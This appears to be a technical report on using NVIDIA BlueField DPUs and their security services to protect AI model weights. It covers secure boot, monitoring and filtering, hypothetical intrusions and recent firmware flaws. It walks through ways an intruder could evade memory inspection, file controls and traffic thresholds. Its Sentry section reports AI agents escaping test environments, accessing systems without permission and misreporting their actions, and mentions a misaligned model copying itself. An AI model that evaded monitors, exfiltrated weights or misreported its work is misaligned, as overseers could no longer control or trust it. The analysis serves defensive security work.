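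Control of the DPU then depends on the management network. In NVIDIA's deployment guide, *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), operators manage each BlueField-3 through its BMC, over a 1 Gb/s link separate from the main network. The guide tells them to replace the factory password with the same administrator password on the BMC of every DPU in the system. An attacker who learned that password and reached the management network could take all of those DPUs out of zero-trust mode. The guide's design places a firewall in front of this network, so control of the DPUs also depends on the firewall.

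According to the same guide, the DPU in zero-trust mode is a barrier between an untrusted host and the network, and the host has no access to the DPU's management functions. NVIDIA claims that attackers on the host cannot bypass the DPU's policies. This is plausible as a description of the design, because root on the host has no legitimate command to change the rules. But the claim applies only to traffic that goes through the DPU, and assumes the DPU's software has no flaw that the host can exploit.

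### Secure boot, from the fuses to the operating system

A DPU's rules also give no protection if someone can replace its software with a version that ignores them. BlueField guards against this with secure boot, in which each piece of software checks the next before handing over control. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes the sequence of checks.

The card starts up by running code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. This code must check the digital signature on the first program it loads, using NVIDIA's public key, the published counterpart of the secret key NVIDIA uses to sign software. The public key is stored outside the chip, where an attacker might swap it, so the chip holds a hash of the genuine key in fuses that can't be reset. The hash is a short value that would differ if anyone altered the key. The ROM code hashes the key it finds and compares the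 two hashes. If they match, it uses the key to check the first program. That program checks the next, and so on through the firmware to the operating system. If any check fails, the card halts or enters a special state.

Secure boot and zero-trust mode stop different attacks. On a card in ordinary DPU mode, a user with root access to the host can start a firmware update, but secure boot should reject firmware without a valid signature. Secure boot would not prevent a switch to NIC mode, which requires no forged software. It also checks programs only as the card starts, so it does not block an attacker who exploits a flaw in a running service.

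NVIDIA leaves operators to manage boot images and their keys. An operator who signs software for the DPU has to protect the signing key about as carefully as the weights, because anyone who stole the key could sign a DPU system without the filter. BlueField-4 also supports attestation, so a remote management system can check what software the card has started.

### The reference monitor

A DPU is supposed to act as what security engineers have long called a reference monitor, a check that stands between programs and the resources they use. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions: every request goes through it, the programs it controls cannot tamper with it, and it is small enough for someone to verify that it works. *SADRA* (Rasifard, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a SmartNIC isolated from the host can check every remote request and resist tampering by the host, but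 does not claim that such cards are in general small enough to verify.

In zero-trust mode, a BlueField running Linux lets data leave through its ports only if it matches one of the DPU's rules. Traffic between GPUs in different nodes uses other network cards, however, and the management ports also bypass the DPU. Nor is the DPU involved when a program copies weights from one area of host memory to another. The DPU therefore checks every request to send data to the storage or front-end network, but not every transfer of data out of the server. NVIDIA says that a BlueField-4 feature called ASTRA extends security and management to the ConnectX-9 cards in some of its Rubin systems, which would reduce the amount of unchecked traffic in those systems.

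In DPU mode, the host can tamper with the check. Zero-trust mode is designed to remove the host's ordinary means of tampering, so an attacker would need a flaw in the card, a way into the management network or physical access.

A DPU with a full Linux system has far too much software for anyone to prove correct. Rasifard and colleagues include in the trusted computing base any firmware or management component that can change the state on which the check depends. By that standard, a BlueField's trusted computing base includes the Linux kernel on the Arm cores, the virtual switch, the card's firmware and BMC, and any service on the card with permission to change the rules. It also includes the machines that manage the DPUs. In NVIDIA's sample deployment, these are three virtual machines that run Kubernetes (a system for managing containers) and a fourth from which administrators can reach every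 device. NVIDIA also promotes BlueField-4 as an open platform for other companies' security software, and every addition increases what an operator has to trust. An exploitable flaw in Linux on the DPU would be as serious as one on the host, although an intruder who already controlled the host would still have to find it and reach it.

Rasifard and colleagues built a narrower check that controls requests from servers to memory elsewhere on the network. It is fixed logic on a reprogrammable chip and makes its decisions without involving host software. The prototype handled 89.5 Gb/s, against 90 to 91 Gb/s with no checks. The researchers proved its security properties for a formal model of the design, so the proof does not rule out a mistake in the circuits. The proof also excludes physical attacks and any compromise of the card.

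Their design checks each request twice, at the server that sends it and at the memory that receives it. The second check is necessary because notice that the owner has withdrawn a permission may not yet have reached the sender's card. The same problem could arise with model weights if a storage system relied on the DPU in the requesting server to check permissions, so the storage system should check them too.

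### Amazon's Nitro and Intel's DPU

Amazon began designing its Nitro System in 2012, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020), and launched it in 2017. It underlies every type of virtual server that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, has introduced since the start of 2018. AWS (2024) divides the system into three parts. Nitro Cards handle networking and storage and control the server. A security chip protects the server's firmware against unauthorised changes. A hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines, does the little virtualisation work that remains on the main processor.

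Nitro differs from BlueField mainly in that its cards are meant to do less. Each card has a fixed function, such as networking or remote storage, and AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes custom AWS chips with purpose-written firmware. AWS's customers get no access to the cards, whereas BlueField's buyers can install their own services on theirs. AWS also makes the server's main board subordinate to a Nitro card, so Nitro has no equivalent of BlueField's default mode, in which the host can reconfigure the device meant to restrict it.

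AWS has had a strong reason to design it this way because it rents out whole servers as "bare metal", with no hypervisor, so a stranger can legitimately have root access to the host. An AI company whose server has been broken into is in much the same position as AWS with a hostile customer.

According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's parts also never start a connection during normal operation. A card waits for commands from AWS's control system, checks them and replies. Even usage statistics leave the card only when the control system requests them. An outgoing connection from the card's controller would therefore indicate a fault or an intruder, and AWS says it has designed the service to react and raise an alarm. An operator could apply the same principle to the management side of a BlueField, but a general-purpose Linux system with many services opens more legitimate connections,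 so an unusual one would be harder to notice.

Most of the evidence for Nitro comes from AWS. In a presentation, AWS (2026) reported that the security company NCC Group had reviewed the architecture in 2023 and affirmed all of its security claims. The review was independent, but an architecture review may not find mistakes in the code.

AWS has since produced stronger evidence for one small component of its hypervisor, which controls all access to the memory of virtual machines. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, a vice president at AWS, says the company has proved mathematically that this component keeps each machine's data private and unaltered. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the source code into a program, work correctly. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who did the work, report that it took about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. The proof does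 not yet cover how the component manages PCIe devices, which include GPUs and network cards.

The proof covers software on the host's processor, in a component that AWS offers on servers with its own Graviton5 chips. It does not cover the firmware of the Nitro Cards, so even Nitro is not evidence that anyone has verified a whole DPU. The proof took a lot of work even though the designers kept the component small so that it could be verified. Verifying a full Linux system on a BlueField would take far more.

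Intel's DPU is closer to BlueField than to Nitro. Like BlueField, it combines a network card with Arm cores, and other companies can buy and program it. Wu and colleagues list it at 200 Gb/s and $4,318, and BlueField-3 at 400 Gb/s and $3,455, with both at 75 watts. The Intel card therefore costs about two and a half times as much per unit of bandwidth. These figures do not show which card isolates better, and a full operating system on Intel's card would be just as hard to verify as one on BlueField.

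### What offloading saves and costs

Moving work to a DPU helps most when the card has circuits suited to the job. Wu and colleagues tested this with floods of connection requests, which attackers use to exhaust a server. Without protection, their host withstood 28,000 packets per second. A standard defence, which makes each client confirm its address before the server does any resource-intensive work, raised this to at most 209,000. They then moved the repetitive parts of the defence to a BlueField-3 and left the record of connections on the host. This version withstood 3 million packets per second without losing any.

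If the DPU fails, the system falls back to the host so that the service stays available. A filter that protects weights would have to cut the connection instead, or an attacker could bypass it by crashing the card. Operators who move both kinds of protection to the same DPU would need to decide how each should behave when the DPU fails.

General-purpose work on the Arm cores benefits less. In *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC*, an early test of the card, Liu, Maltzahn and colleagues (2021) found that its eight cores could fill only about 60 percent of a 100 Gb/s connection with packets they generated themselves, while the host could fill all of it with five threads. When the cores only forwarded the host's packets, 75 to 82 percent of their capacity remained free.

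Wahlgren and colleagues investigated what causes such limits in BlueField-3. They wrote a program that bundles an application's small messages by destination and sends them on. They tested five scientific and data-analysis applications with this program running on the same host cores as the application, on a second Intel processor in the server, or on the DPU. The table shows speed relative to the setup with shared host cores, so a figure below 1 means the application ran more slowly.

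| Application | On a second Intel processor | On the DPU |
|---|---|---|
| Particle simulation | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Sparse matrix transpose | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Histogram | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| Shortest paths in a graph | 1.68 | 0.99 |
| Triangle counting in a graph | 1.35 | 0.83 |

The DPU helped applications that did a lot of work in memory for each byte they sent, because it freed the host for that work. Applications that mostly exchanged messages gained nothing or slowed down.

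To find the bottleneck, the researchers ran the histogram again while overloading one part of the system at a time. Extra traffic on the link between host and DPU made no significant difference, but extra use of the DPU's memory cut performance by 17 percent. The message program loaded 249 megabytes from main memory on the Intel processor and 153 gigabytes on the DPU, about 625 times as much. The Intel processor can place incoming network data directly in its cache, the small, fast memory next to the cores. BlueField-3 apparently does not do this, so its cores fetch the data from slower memory.

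The finding matters for security software that examines the contents of every packet, because it would also have to read a lot of incoming data on the Arm cores. It matters much less for a firewall that checks the first packet of a flow and leaves the rest to the embedded switch. Operators therefore have a performance reason to choose the shallower check. The tests covered five applications on small systems, so they cannot establish how large the penalty would be for a particular security product.

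BlueField-4 has more cores and faster memory, which may relieve the bottleneck. Wahlgren and colleagues could not test it, but they tested NVIDIA's Grace processor, on which BlueField-4's cores are based, with a separate network card. Grace had to fetch an amount of data from main memory equal to 48 percent of the data received, compared with 30 percent on BlueField-3 and almost none on the Intel processor. If BlueField-4 handles incoming data in the same way, its extra cores will still have to fetch much of each packet from main memory before inspecting it.

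## Security software that runs on the data processing unit

A data processing unit (DPU) that the host cannot reconfigure still protects weights only as well as the software it runs. NVIDIA supplies a set of libraries and ready-made services called DOCA for its BlueField cards, and three of them could hinder a thief who has broken into a server. Argus reads the host's memory to detect intruders, Vault controls which programs may open which files, and Flow filters network traffic. According to *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, an outside commentary on a product line that NVIDIA launched on 31 May 2026, Argus reports to an external security system, while Vault and Flow can also refuse a request.

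### Argus: reading the host's memory

Detection software on the host relies on information from the operating system, and an intruder with root access can falsify that information. As an alternative, NVIDIA proposed in an early post that a BlueField card copy parts of the host's memory by direct memory access (DMA). The copying involves no program on the host, so malicious software there cannot interfere with it or detect it.

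Argus is the product that uses this method. Memory holds only numbers, so Argus must first work out what they mean. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* and a later post by NVIDIA describe roughly this sequence:

1. Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel on the host, because the layout of the kernel's records differs between versions.
2. It loads a profile for that version, made up of a map of the host's physical memory and a list of where the kernel keeps its main data structures.
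3. It checks that the profile fits. If not, it tries another, and it reports an error if none fits.
4. It reads the kernel's records of processes (running programs) and follows the memory addresses in them to related records. This gives a list of processes with their open files, memory areas, threads and TCP connections, the type of connection that most internet services use.
5. A policy engine compares this list with what the operator expects and discards unimportant differences.
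6. Argus logs the rest as events, which only describe activity, or as alerts, which call for investigation.
7. It waits for an interval that the operator has set and scans again.

The comparison works best for containers. NVIDIA points out that containers started from the same image should all behave alike, so Argus can compute a hash of each program and library in use and compare it with the original. These are some of the messages in NVIDIA's guide:

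| What Argus detects | Type | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A program that is missing from the container's image or differs from it | Alert | High |
| An approved program in the wrong folder or with unexpected options | Alert | High |
| A library that is missing from the image or differs from it | Alert | High |
| A hidden process | Alert | High |
| A command shell that someone controls over the network | Alert | High |
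| An area of memory that becomes executable | Alert | Medium |
| A TCP connection that carries more data than a set threshold | Alert | Low |
| A newly opened file | Event | Information |

NVIDIA's alert ratings for Argus are better suited to finding foreign programs than large thefts. The message most relevant to weight theft, which reports that a connection has carried more data than a threshold set by the operator, gets the lowest rating. When Argus records an open file, it includes the process and a number for the file, but not the file's name. NVIDIA said in May 2026 that Argus monitors which files each process accesses and what it does with them, so newer versions may record more. By default, Argus writes its messages only to logs on the DPU, and the operator must turn on forwarding to send them elsewhere.

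Argus reads selected structures because copying all of the host's memory would take too long. NVIDIA calculated that a card with 16 lanes of an older PCIe generation could copy 32 gigabytes of memory per second. At that speed, copying the 2 terabytes in a DGX B300 host would take about a minute. NVIDIA's researchers therefore adapted Volatility, a tool that investigators use to analyse saved copies of memory, to run on the BlueField's own cores and fetch only the parts it needed. They showed that the approach was feasible but did not report how many attacks it detected.

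### Vault: controlling access to files

Vault relies on SNAP, the DOCA software that makes remote storage appear to the host as a local device. An ordinary drive receives requests for numbered blocks of data, which do not identify a file. According to NVIDIA, SNAP presents a file system, so the DPU receives requests to open, read or write a particular file. Vault holds each request, gets details from Argus about the process that made it, and allows or blocks the request based on the process, the file and the action. A policy might let the inference engine read the weight file, let one update program replace it, and block every other process.

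NVIDIA says Vault can also restrict which programs run and prevent the creation of new files. A blocked attempt to open a weight file is useful evidence of a possible attack, since unauthorized attempts are rarely innocent.

NVIDIA claims that Vault continues to enforce its policy when an attacker has compromised the host's operating system. This is partly right, because an attacker with root on the host cannot switch Vault off or edit its rules. But the DPU cannot independently identify the process that made a request. Vault gets this information from Argus, which gets it from records that the host's kernel writes, and an attacker who controls the kernel may be able to forge them. Vault also bases its decision on the requested file and action, which are more reliable because the DPU returns only that file and performs only that action.

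Vault also checks only requests that reach the DPU, so it cannot protect any copy of the weights left in the page cache.

According to WWT, a technology reseller, Argus and Vault in a large NVIDIA installation run on the DPU of the machine that makes a storage request, while the DPU in the storage server normally runs only network software. A thief with stolen storage credentials could therefore avoid Vault's checks by connecting from a machine without Vault, and would face only the storage system's own checks, if it had any.

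### Flow: controlling the network

Flow is a library for building firewalls and similar software. A developer describes a series of tests and actions for packets, and the DPU's network hardware carries them out. According to NVIDIA, a main use is a firewall that filters packets by address, port number and connection. The firewall can also filter encrypted traffic, because encryption hides a packet's contents but not its address.

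Such a firewall uses connection tracking, meaning it keeps a table of current connections and checks each packet against it. If customers reach an inference server through a gateway, the firewall can let the gateway open connections to the server and let the server reply, but block any connection the server tries to open itself. Without the table, the firewall could not easily distinguish a reply from the start of a new transfer.

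Operators can use the same rules to segment a network so that each machine can reach only the few others it needs, and an intruder on one server cannot easily move to the next. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN and Argus DPU* shows how to give each customer of a shared data centre a separate virtual network and control any routes between them. Other companies can also supply the rules. For example, Illumio has a version of its segmentation software that runs on a BlueField card together with Argus.

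Segmentation protects weights only on the networks it covers, and in the DGX B300 it does not cover the accelerator fabric. NVIDIA addresses this in its newer Astra design, where one DOCA service controls the front-end network and another controls connections between GPU nodes. WWT notes that all Ethernet traffic between racks then crosses a BlueField-4, which it calls the main point of enforcement. Inside a rack, however, 72 GPUs exchange data over their own switches, where Ethernet rules do not apply.

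NVIDIA says DOCA enforces network and file access policies at up to 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), but gives no test conditions. The figure is the rated speed of BlueField-4's network connection, so NVIDIA is in effect claiming that the checks do not slow traffic. That is plausible for simple rules enforced in hardware, but less plausible for software that reads the contents of every packet, because a memory bottleneck like the one in BlueField-3 would slow it more.

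### An intruder with root access to an inference host

A hypothetical server runs the one-terabyte example model. The inference engine runs in a container and loads the weights from remote storage through Vault. Flow allows connections from the customer gateway to the server and from the server to storage, and blocks all others. The DPU is in zero-trust mode, so the host cannot change its settings. An intruder gains root access and tries to copy the weight file to a machine outside the building.

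The intruder first needs a program to copy the weights. If the intruder runs a new program in the container, Argus should raise a high-severity alert because the program is not in the container's image. A copying tool that came with the host's operating system is harder to detect because it runs outside the container and there is no image to compare it with. The operator would need a separate list of approved programs for the host.

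When the program tries to open the weight file, Vault blocks it because only the inference engine has permission, and the operator learns of the attempt. The intruder can then copy the weights from the page cache or GPU memory. Vault cannot block this because neither action requires a request to storage.

The intruder now has the weights but still has to send them out. Flow blocks connections to unknown machines, so the intruder has to find a destination that the rules allow, which might be storage. Vault can forbid the creation of new files there, but if the policy lets some program write, the intruder may try to use that program. A copy on shared storage would still be inside the building, but a machine with weaker rules might be able to reach it.

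If a mistake in the operator's rules lets the transfer start, it may be over in 20 seconds. Argus may report an unusually large transfer, but a person who reads the alert a minute later would be too late to stop it. The operator would need an automatic response that cuts the connection, and would have to accept that it will sometimes cut a legitimate one.

In this case, a short list of allowed destinations gives most of the protection, and it works without knowledge of the host's memory. Vault adds less protection on a server that is already running the model, because that server contains other copies of the weights. It is more useful on machines that can reach the storage system but have no reason to load the weights.

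### An intruder inside the inference process

The intruder might instead exploit a flaw in the inference engine and take control of its process, which requires no root access. The process already has the weights, and the DPU's rules allow it to read them again.

Vault therefore permits the request, and Flow permits the replies to the customer gateway. Argus finds an approved program with the correct hash. The intruder may still leave traces, for example by loading a new library, starting a command shell or making an area of memory executable. However, many inference engines also load new libraries and make memory executable in normal operation, because they compile some of their code when they start. An operator who gets a false alert at every start will probably make an exception for this behavior, which an intruder can exploit.

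Engines such as vLLM are also written largely in Python, a language run by a separate program called the interpreter. NVIDIA's guide describes hashes of compiled programs and libraries, which can confirm that the interpreter is genuine but not that it is running the intended code. NVIDIA also says that Argus extracts information only from kernel structures, to protect users' privacy. If so, Argus would not examine an intruder's Python code inside the engine, because that code would be in the process's own memory.

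The amount of data is a better clue. Suppose the server normally sends 20,000 tokens per second, at about 5 bytes each. That is about 100 kilobytes per second, so sending a terabyte would take almost four months. An intruder who sent the weights at 400 Gb/s would raise outgoing traffic by a factor of 500,000, which even a crude threshold would catch. But a patient intruder could send the weights more slowly, and the Argus threshold applies to each TCP connection separately. A cap on total outgoing data would address slow theft more directly.

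### What memory inspection can miss

In both cases so far, the readings from host memory were accurate. NVIDIA calls this memory "the authoritative source of truth for system activity". Argus copies the bytes in memory accurately, but their meaning comes from structures that the kernel maintains, and an intruder who controls the kernel can write false information into those structures.

Malicious software has long hidden processes by removing their records from the kernel's list. Argus has an alert for this, though NVIDIA's guide does not explain how the alert works. Detection tools usually compare several places where the kernel records its processes, and treat a process as hidden if it is missing from one of them. An intruder with full control could change all of these records, or run code in the kernel, where it needs no process. The guide lists no alert for an added kernel module (code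 loaded into the kernel) or for altered kernel code. The guide describes a 2025 version, however, and the July 2026 release listed on NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus* page may detect more. The method can be extended to cover kernel modules, since Volatility already lists them.

Forging the records is still much harder than stopping a security program on the host. The intruder has to work out which structures Argus reads and change them without crashing the system. The DPU also handles the host's traffic, so an operator can compare that traffic with the kernel's records. If the DPU forwards packets for a connection that is missing from the records, something on the host is probably hiding that connection.

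Timing is a second weakness. Argus scans at intervals, which the operator can set in milliseconds, seconds or minutes. If it scanned once a second, a program that ran for 50 milliseconds would have about a 5 percent chance of being active during a scan. Copying a terabyte takes long enough to appear in several scans, but the step that prepares the theft, such as inserting code into another process, may take only a moment. Argus would then have to detect the lasting effects of that step. The host also keeps working during a scan, and NVIDIA acknowledges that if a record moves after Argus has read its address, Argus will read the wrong page. Faster reading makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

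Argus also has limits on how many processes, threads, open files and memory areas it monitors. It sends a message when it reaches a limit, so an operator who ignores the message may not know that part of the host isn't being monitored.

GPU memory is a larger gap for weights. NVIDIA's guide describes reading host memory but does not mention GPU memory, which holds the weights while the model is in service. Argus can list the host process that controls a GPU, but that does not establish what the GPU is computing or sending. The guide's network alerts all concern TCP, whereas GPUs in different nodes usually exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between the memories of two machines without the kernel's TCP software. An operator would need controls on the accelerator fabric to cover that route.

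### A host setting that Argus depends on

Argus can read the host's memory only if the host allows the card to access it. Modern processors have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the memory that each device can access by DMA. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* page tells operators to turn the IOMMU off or put it in passthrough mode on servers without virtual machines, and to have it on and in passthrough mode on servers with them. In passthrough mode, devices that the host itself uses can access the host's memory without the usual restrictions. Illumio gives the same instruction for its own product.

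The operator thus gives up the IOMMU's protection against faulty or malicious devices in order to gain another. In passthrough mode, a malicious card elsewhere in the server might be able to read the model weights from host memory. RAND lists tampered equipment from suppliers as one way to steal model weights.

The host's operating system also controls the setting, so an intruder with root access could change it and block Argus's readings. Argus would keep running on the DPU and could report the failure. Ordinary kernel updates can cause similar errors when operators prepare the profiles by hand, because each update requires new ones. Operators who get used to such errors may overlook one that an attacker caused.

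NVIDIA's documents differ on how much the host must cooperate. *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) treats the host as untrusted and says Argus requires no host configuration or active participation. An earlier edition of the *DOCA Argus Service Guide* makes a similar claim, but also tells operators to disable one of the host's memory-addressing features and, if DMA fails on an AMD processor, to turn on passthrough. The later guide also asks for passthrough only if DMA fails. Operators should therefore test Argus on the exact server and kernel they use, and retest after changing either.

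### When the processor encrypts memory

Confidential computing conflicts with this kind of inspection because it is meant to stop anything outside a virtual machine, including devices that use DMA, from reading the machine's memory. Argus is outside the virtual machine and needs to read its kernel structures. Argus could still inspect the unencrypted part of the host, but the whole virtual machine would appear there as one or a few processes, and Argus could not list the programs inside it.

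Neither NVIDIA's guide to Argus nor its page on IOMMU requirements mentions encrypted host memory. NVIDIA does combine BlueField cards with confidential computing. Its *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* gives an example server with two AMD processors, eight GPUs and a BlueField-3. It calls for the host to check its memory encryption and IOMMU, among other things, before starting a protected virtual machine. The DPU in such a server can still filter traffic, but Argus may not be able to examine the protected memory.

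Both ways around the conflict have drawbacks. The operator could run detection software inside the virtual machine, where it would share a trust boundary with the system it monitors. Or the virtual machine could give the DPU access to its protected memory, which newer processors allow for devices that can prove their identity and state. The DPU would then join the trusted computing base, and anyone who took it over could read the weights.

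Without Argus, Vault also becomes less precise. It cannot identify which process inside the virtual machine is requesting a file, so it would have to grant permission to the whole machine. Flow is unaffected because packets still leave through the card.

Encryption would stop an intruder with root on the host from reading the page cache, and also GPU memory if it covers the GPUs. DPU software cannot prevent either. Encryption would not stop an intruder who controls the inference process, because that process works inside the protected memory, and Argus would no longer detect the traces this intruder leaves. For protecting weights, encryption still looks worth the loss of detection, because it removes the easiest ways to copy them from the host, and Argus has only a modest chance of detecting a careful intruder inside the process.

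### The claim of 1,000 times faster detection

When NVIDIA launched Argus in 2025, it said the software detected threats up to 1,000 times faster than "existing agentless solutions". Agentless tools work without a program on the monitored machine. In May 2026, NVIDIA repeated the figure for DOCA on BlueField-4, but compared it with "software-only agentless approaches". GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX* uses a third wording, "existing agentless runtime solutions".

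Neither of NVIDIA's posts names a product used in the comparison, gives a detection time in seconds, describes a test or cites an independent one. The multiple is also the same for both generations, although the newer card has more cores and faster memory, which suggests that it was not carefully measured for either.

Without a baseline, the claim is little help in judging whether the software could stop a theft. Some agentless tools scan a machine only at long intervals. 1,000 times faster would mean about 86 seconds compared with a daily scan, or 3.6 seconds compared with an hourly one. A DGX B300's DPU port can send a terabyte in 20 seconds, so 86 seconds would be too slow, while 3.6 seconds might be fast enough.

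The comparison also leaves out security programs on the host, which most companies use. The operating system can notify such a program as soon as a process starts, so it may react faster than a DPU that scans at intervals. The argument for Argus is that it is harder to disable. NVIDIA also claimed in the 2025 post that Argus eliminates false positives, but did not explain how it measured this. An operator who wants to cut connections automatically needs to know the false positive rate as much as the speed.

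### Sentry: monitoring AI agents

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced Sentry, which uses DOCA to monitor AI agents (NVIDIA, 2026). In these programs, a model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. NVIDIA cited reports from several leading AI developers that agents had escaped from test environments and accessed systems without permission, and that some had misreported what they did. A monitor that relies on an agent's own account would be of little use against an agent that misreports its actions.

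NVIDIA (2026) described the design in more detail on 21 October. The agents run on NVIDIA's Vera processors inside OpenShell, software that confines each agent and controls its access to files, networks and other resources. A BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agents' machine and the model. On the card, a new component called DOCA Tower acts as a gateway, inspecting traffic in both directions, while Argus supplies information about the agent's container or virtual machine. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary.

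Tower mainly adds control over content. A firewall built with Flow can control whether an agent may connect to the model, and Tower can also examine the agent's prompts and the model's answers. If the traffic is encrypted, Tower has to decrypt it first. According to a machine-written summary on NVIDIA's post, Tower does this and checks each request against the operator's rules. The DPU then handles readable prompts and answers, so a flaw in Tower could expose them. Tower is built on Envoy, a large open-source program, which adds to the code that operators have to trust.

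Keeping agents and weights on separate machines may do more to prevent weight theft than inspecting traffic. An agent that reaches its model over a network can run on a machine that holds no weights. If it breaks out of OpenShell and gains root access there, it still has to attack a second machine, and the DPU controls its path to the model. This also offers some protection against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself, which Thiergart and colleagues count as an insider threat. The separation does not keep the weights from an intruder who already controls the inference process. A gateway that reads the model's answers might notice stolen data that is clearly not normal text, but a careful intruder could disguise it.

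NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that there were few details behind this claim, and that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. Sentry also has to detect a problem before it can cut the connection, which adds to the delay. It can do so immediately when an agent breaks a fixed rule, such as by using a banned tool. Detection is much harder when each request is permitted and only the sequence is suspicious. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* reports that Sentry can use specialised AI models to look for such behaviour, but considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity. That will depend on the operator's rules, the accuracy of those models and the isolation of the card.

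## Attacks on the isolating hardware itself

Monitoring and filtering on the data processing unit (DPU) protect model weights only while the DPU is intact. Armada's *Secure and Measured Boot*, a guide to software that uses a BlueField-3 to check servers, makes the usual assumption that the DPU's boot process remains protected even if an attacker compromises the host's firmware. In 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three serious flaws in its cards, and two outside researchers broke a boot protection on the BlueField-3.

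### Flaws within reach of a virtual machine

A network card can appear to a server as many smaller cards, called virtual functions. An operator can give each one directly to a single virtual machine or container. Direct access is fast because the host's operating system does not have to handle every packet. But it also lets programs in the virtual machine send commands straight to the card's firmware, which may have a bug they can exploit.

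On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed two such mistakes, listed as CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) reproduce NVIDIA's description, which is the same for both. A user with access to a virtual function can send crafted input to the card's command interface and make the card write outside the memory reserved for that data. This may let the user run code on the device. The flaws affect BlueField DPUs and ConnectX network cards.

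A customer who rents a virtual machine with a virtual function already has the access needed for an attack, without first breaking into the host. An intruder with root access to the host would usually have it too, because the host's administrator assigns the virtual functions.

NVIDIA's short description does not cover what an attacker could do next on a BlueField. Running code in the network engine's firmware might let the attacker send packets that the embedded switch should block, but it would not necessarily give them control of the Arm cores, where Argus and the software part of a firewall run.

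A third flaw, CVE-2026-65094, is closer to those cores. It is in Virtio-Net, DPU software that imitates a standard virtual network card so that a virtual machine needs no special driver. According to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*, a virtual machine user with few privileges could send a message that writes data of their choice to unintended places in the BlueField-3's memory, and then run code. Virtio-Net's controller runs on the Arm cores, so the attacker's code might run beside the DPU's security software. Operators who do not use Virtio-Net are not exposed.

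Cyber Security News reports that NVIDIA found this flaw itself and knew of no attacks that used it. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the fixes to 28 July.

### What a severity of 9.0 measures

NVIDIA gave all three flaws a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score of 9.0 out of 10, the lowest that counts as critical. CVSS calculates the score from eight properties of the flaw. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether anyone besides the attacker has to do something. The fifth is whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. The last three are the harm to secrecy, to the correctness of data and to availability.

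For CVE-2025-23350, NVIDIA answered that the attacker must be on a neighbouring network and needs few privileges, that the attack is simple and needs nobody's help, that damage can spread, and that all three harms are high. In the CVSS formula, these answers give 6.048 points for harm and 2.268 for ease of attack. Because damage can spread, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08, which gives 8.98, and rounds up to 9.0. Changing a single answer gives these scores:

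| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own answers | 9.0 |
| The attacker must already be on the machine | 8.8 |
| The attacker can be anywhere on a network | 9.9 |
| Damage stays within the flawed component | 8.0 |

The attacker's position is debatable. NVIDIA describes the attacker as a "local user", which suggests a score of 8.8, but scores the attack as coming from an adjacent network, which gives 9.0. In *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026), the US standards agency NIST, which checks some of these scores, changed "adjacent network" to "network" for another NVIDIA flaw because it had too little information. The same change here would raise the score to 9.9, so the difference between 8.8 and 9.0 means little.

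The score also leaves out how likely an attack is and what the server contains. NVIDIA calls its risk assessment an average across many kinds of installation. Dell's *DSA-2026-108* (2026) advises customers to consider two further CVSS scores, which account for available exploits and fixes and for the customer's own systems. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) lists no known exploitation and an estimated probability of exploitation below 1 percent. Such estimates rely on detected attacks, so they are a poor guide to the risk from a state that saves a flaw for one important target.

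Severity scores can also understate flaws in a DPU. On 21 October 2025, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) disclosed CVE-2025-23299, another flaw in BlueField and ConnectX cards, which could let a privileged user on the server run code through the management interface. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025122912* (2025) rated it low, presumably because the attacker must already have high privileges. That rating is reasonable for an ordinary network card, whose owner trusts the host's administrator, but a DPU has to withstand an intruder with root access to the host. For weight protection, this flaw could therefore matter as much as the critical ones.

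Flaws can also let an attacker change the card's settings without running code on it. In September 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of CVE-2025-23256, which could let an attacker with local access change a BlueField's configuration without proper permission.

### Malicious software that starts before the DPU's operating system

*Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a 2026 conference talk by Lyakhov and Michael, demonstrated an attack on the boot process of a BlueField-3 DPU. The work came from Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security. The researchers bypassed secure boot in the card's UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system, and installed a bootkit. This malicious software loads before the operating system and can change how everything after it behaves. The researchers call it the first known DPU bootkit. They then used direct memory access (DMA) to attack the host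 from the DPU.

Lyakhov and Michael do not state in their public summary what access they needed, and the importance of the attack depends on it. If root on the host was enough, an intruder could go from the host to the DPU, and the usual assumption is wrong for that version of the card. If they needed administrator access to the DPU, the attacker would already control its rules, and the bootkit would mainly help keep and hide that control. If they needed physical access, the attack would be useful to insiders and suppliers but not to a remote intruder. The summary also gives no CVE number and mentions no fix.

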